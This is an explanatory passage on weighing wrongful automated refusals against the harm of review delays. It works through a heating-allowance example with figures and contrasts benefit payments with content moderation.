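Careful review also hurts people if it makes them wait. When a shortage of pharmacists lengthened waits for prescriptions, many pharmacies closed or shortened their hours, according to RetailWire's *Walgreens is ditching task-based performance metrics for pharmacists* (2022). A pharmacist who takes longer over each prescription may prevent an error but leave another patient without medicine.

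The harm from wrongful refusals and the harm from delays can sometimes both be measured in days without the benefit. Suppose 100 people apply for the heating allowance and 80 are entitled to it. The software correctly recommends granting it to 75 people and refusing 20, but wrongly recommends refusing the other five. If hurried officers confirm every recommendation, those five people go without the allowance for all 180 days of the cold season, a total of 900 days. Careful review would correct all five errors, but if it delayed every decision by more than about 11 days, the 80 entitled applicants would together go without the allowance for more than 900 days.

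The agency can avoid most of this loss by paying the 75 immediately and reviewing only the 25 recommended refusals. Then only the five applicants wrongly marked for refusal lose anything by waiting, and the review could take almost 180 days before it did more harm than the errors it prevented.

This works because a mistaken payment does fairly little damage and the agency can often recover the money. In content moderation, either choice can hurt someone while the case waits, because a threatening post stays up or a harmless one stays hidden until a moderator reads it. A platform can't remove that harm by automating one of the two answers, so it has to hire enough moderators or accept more mistakes.
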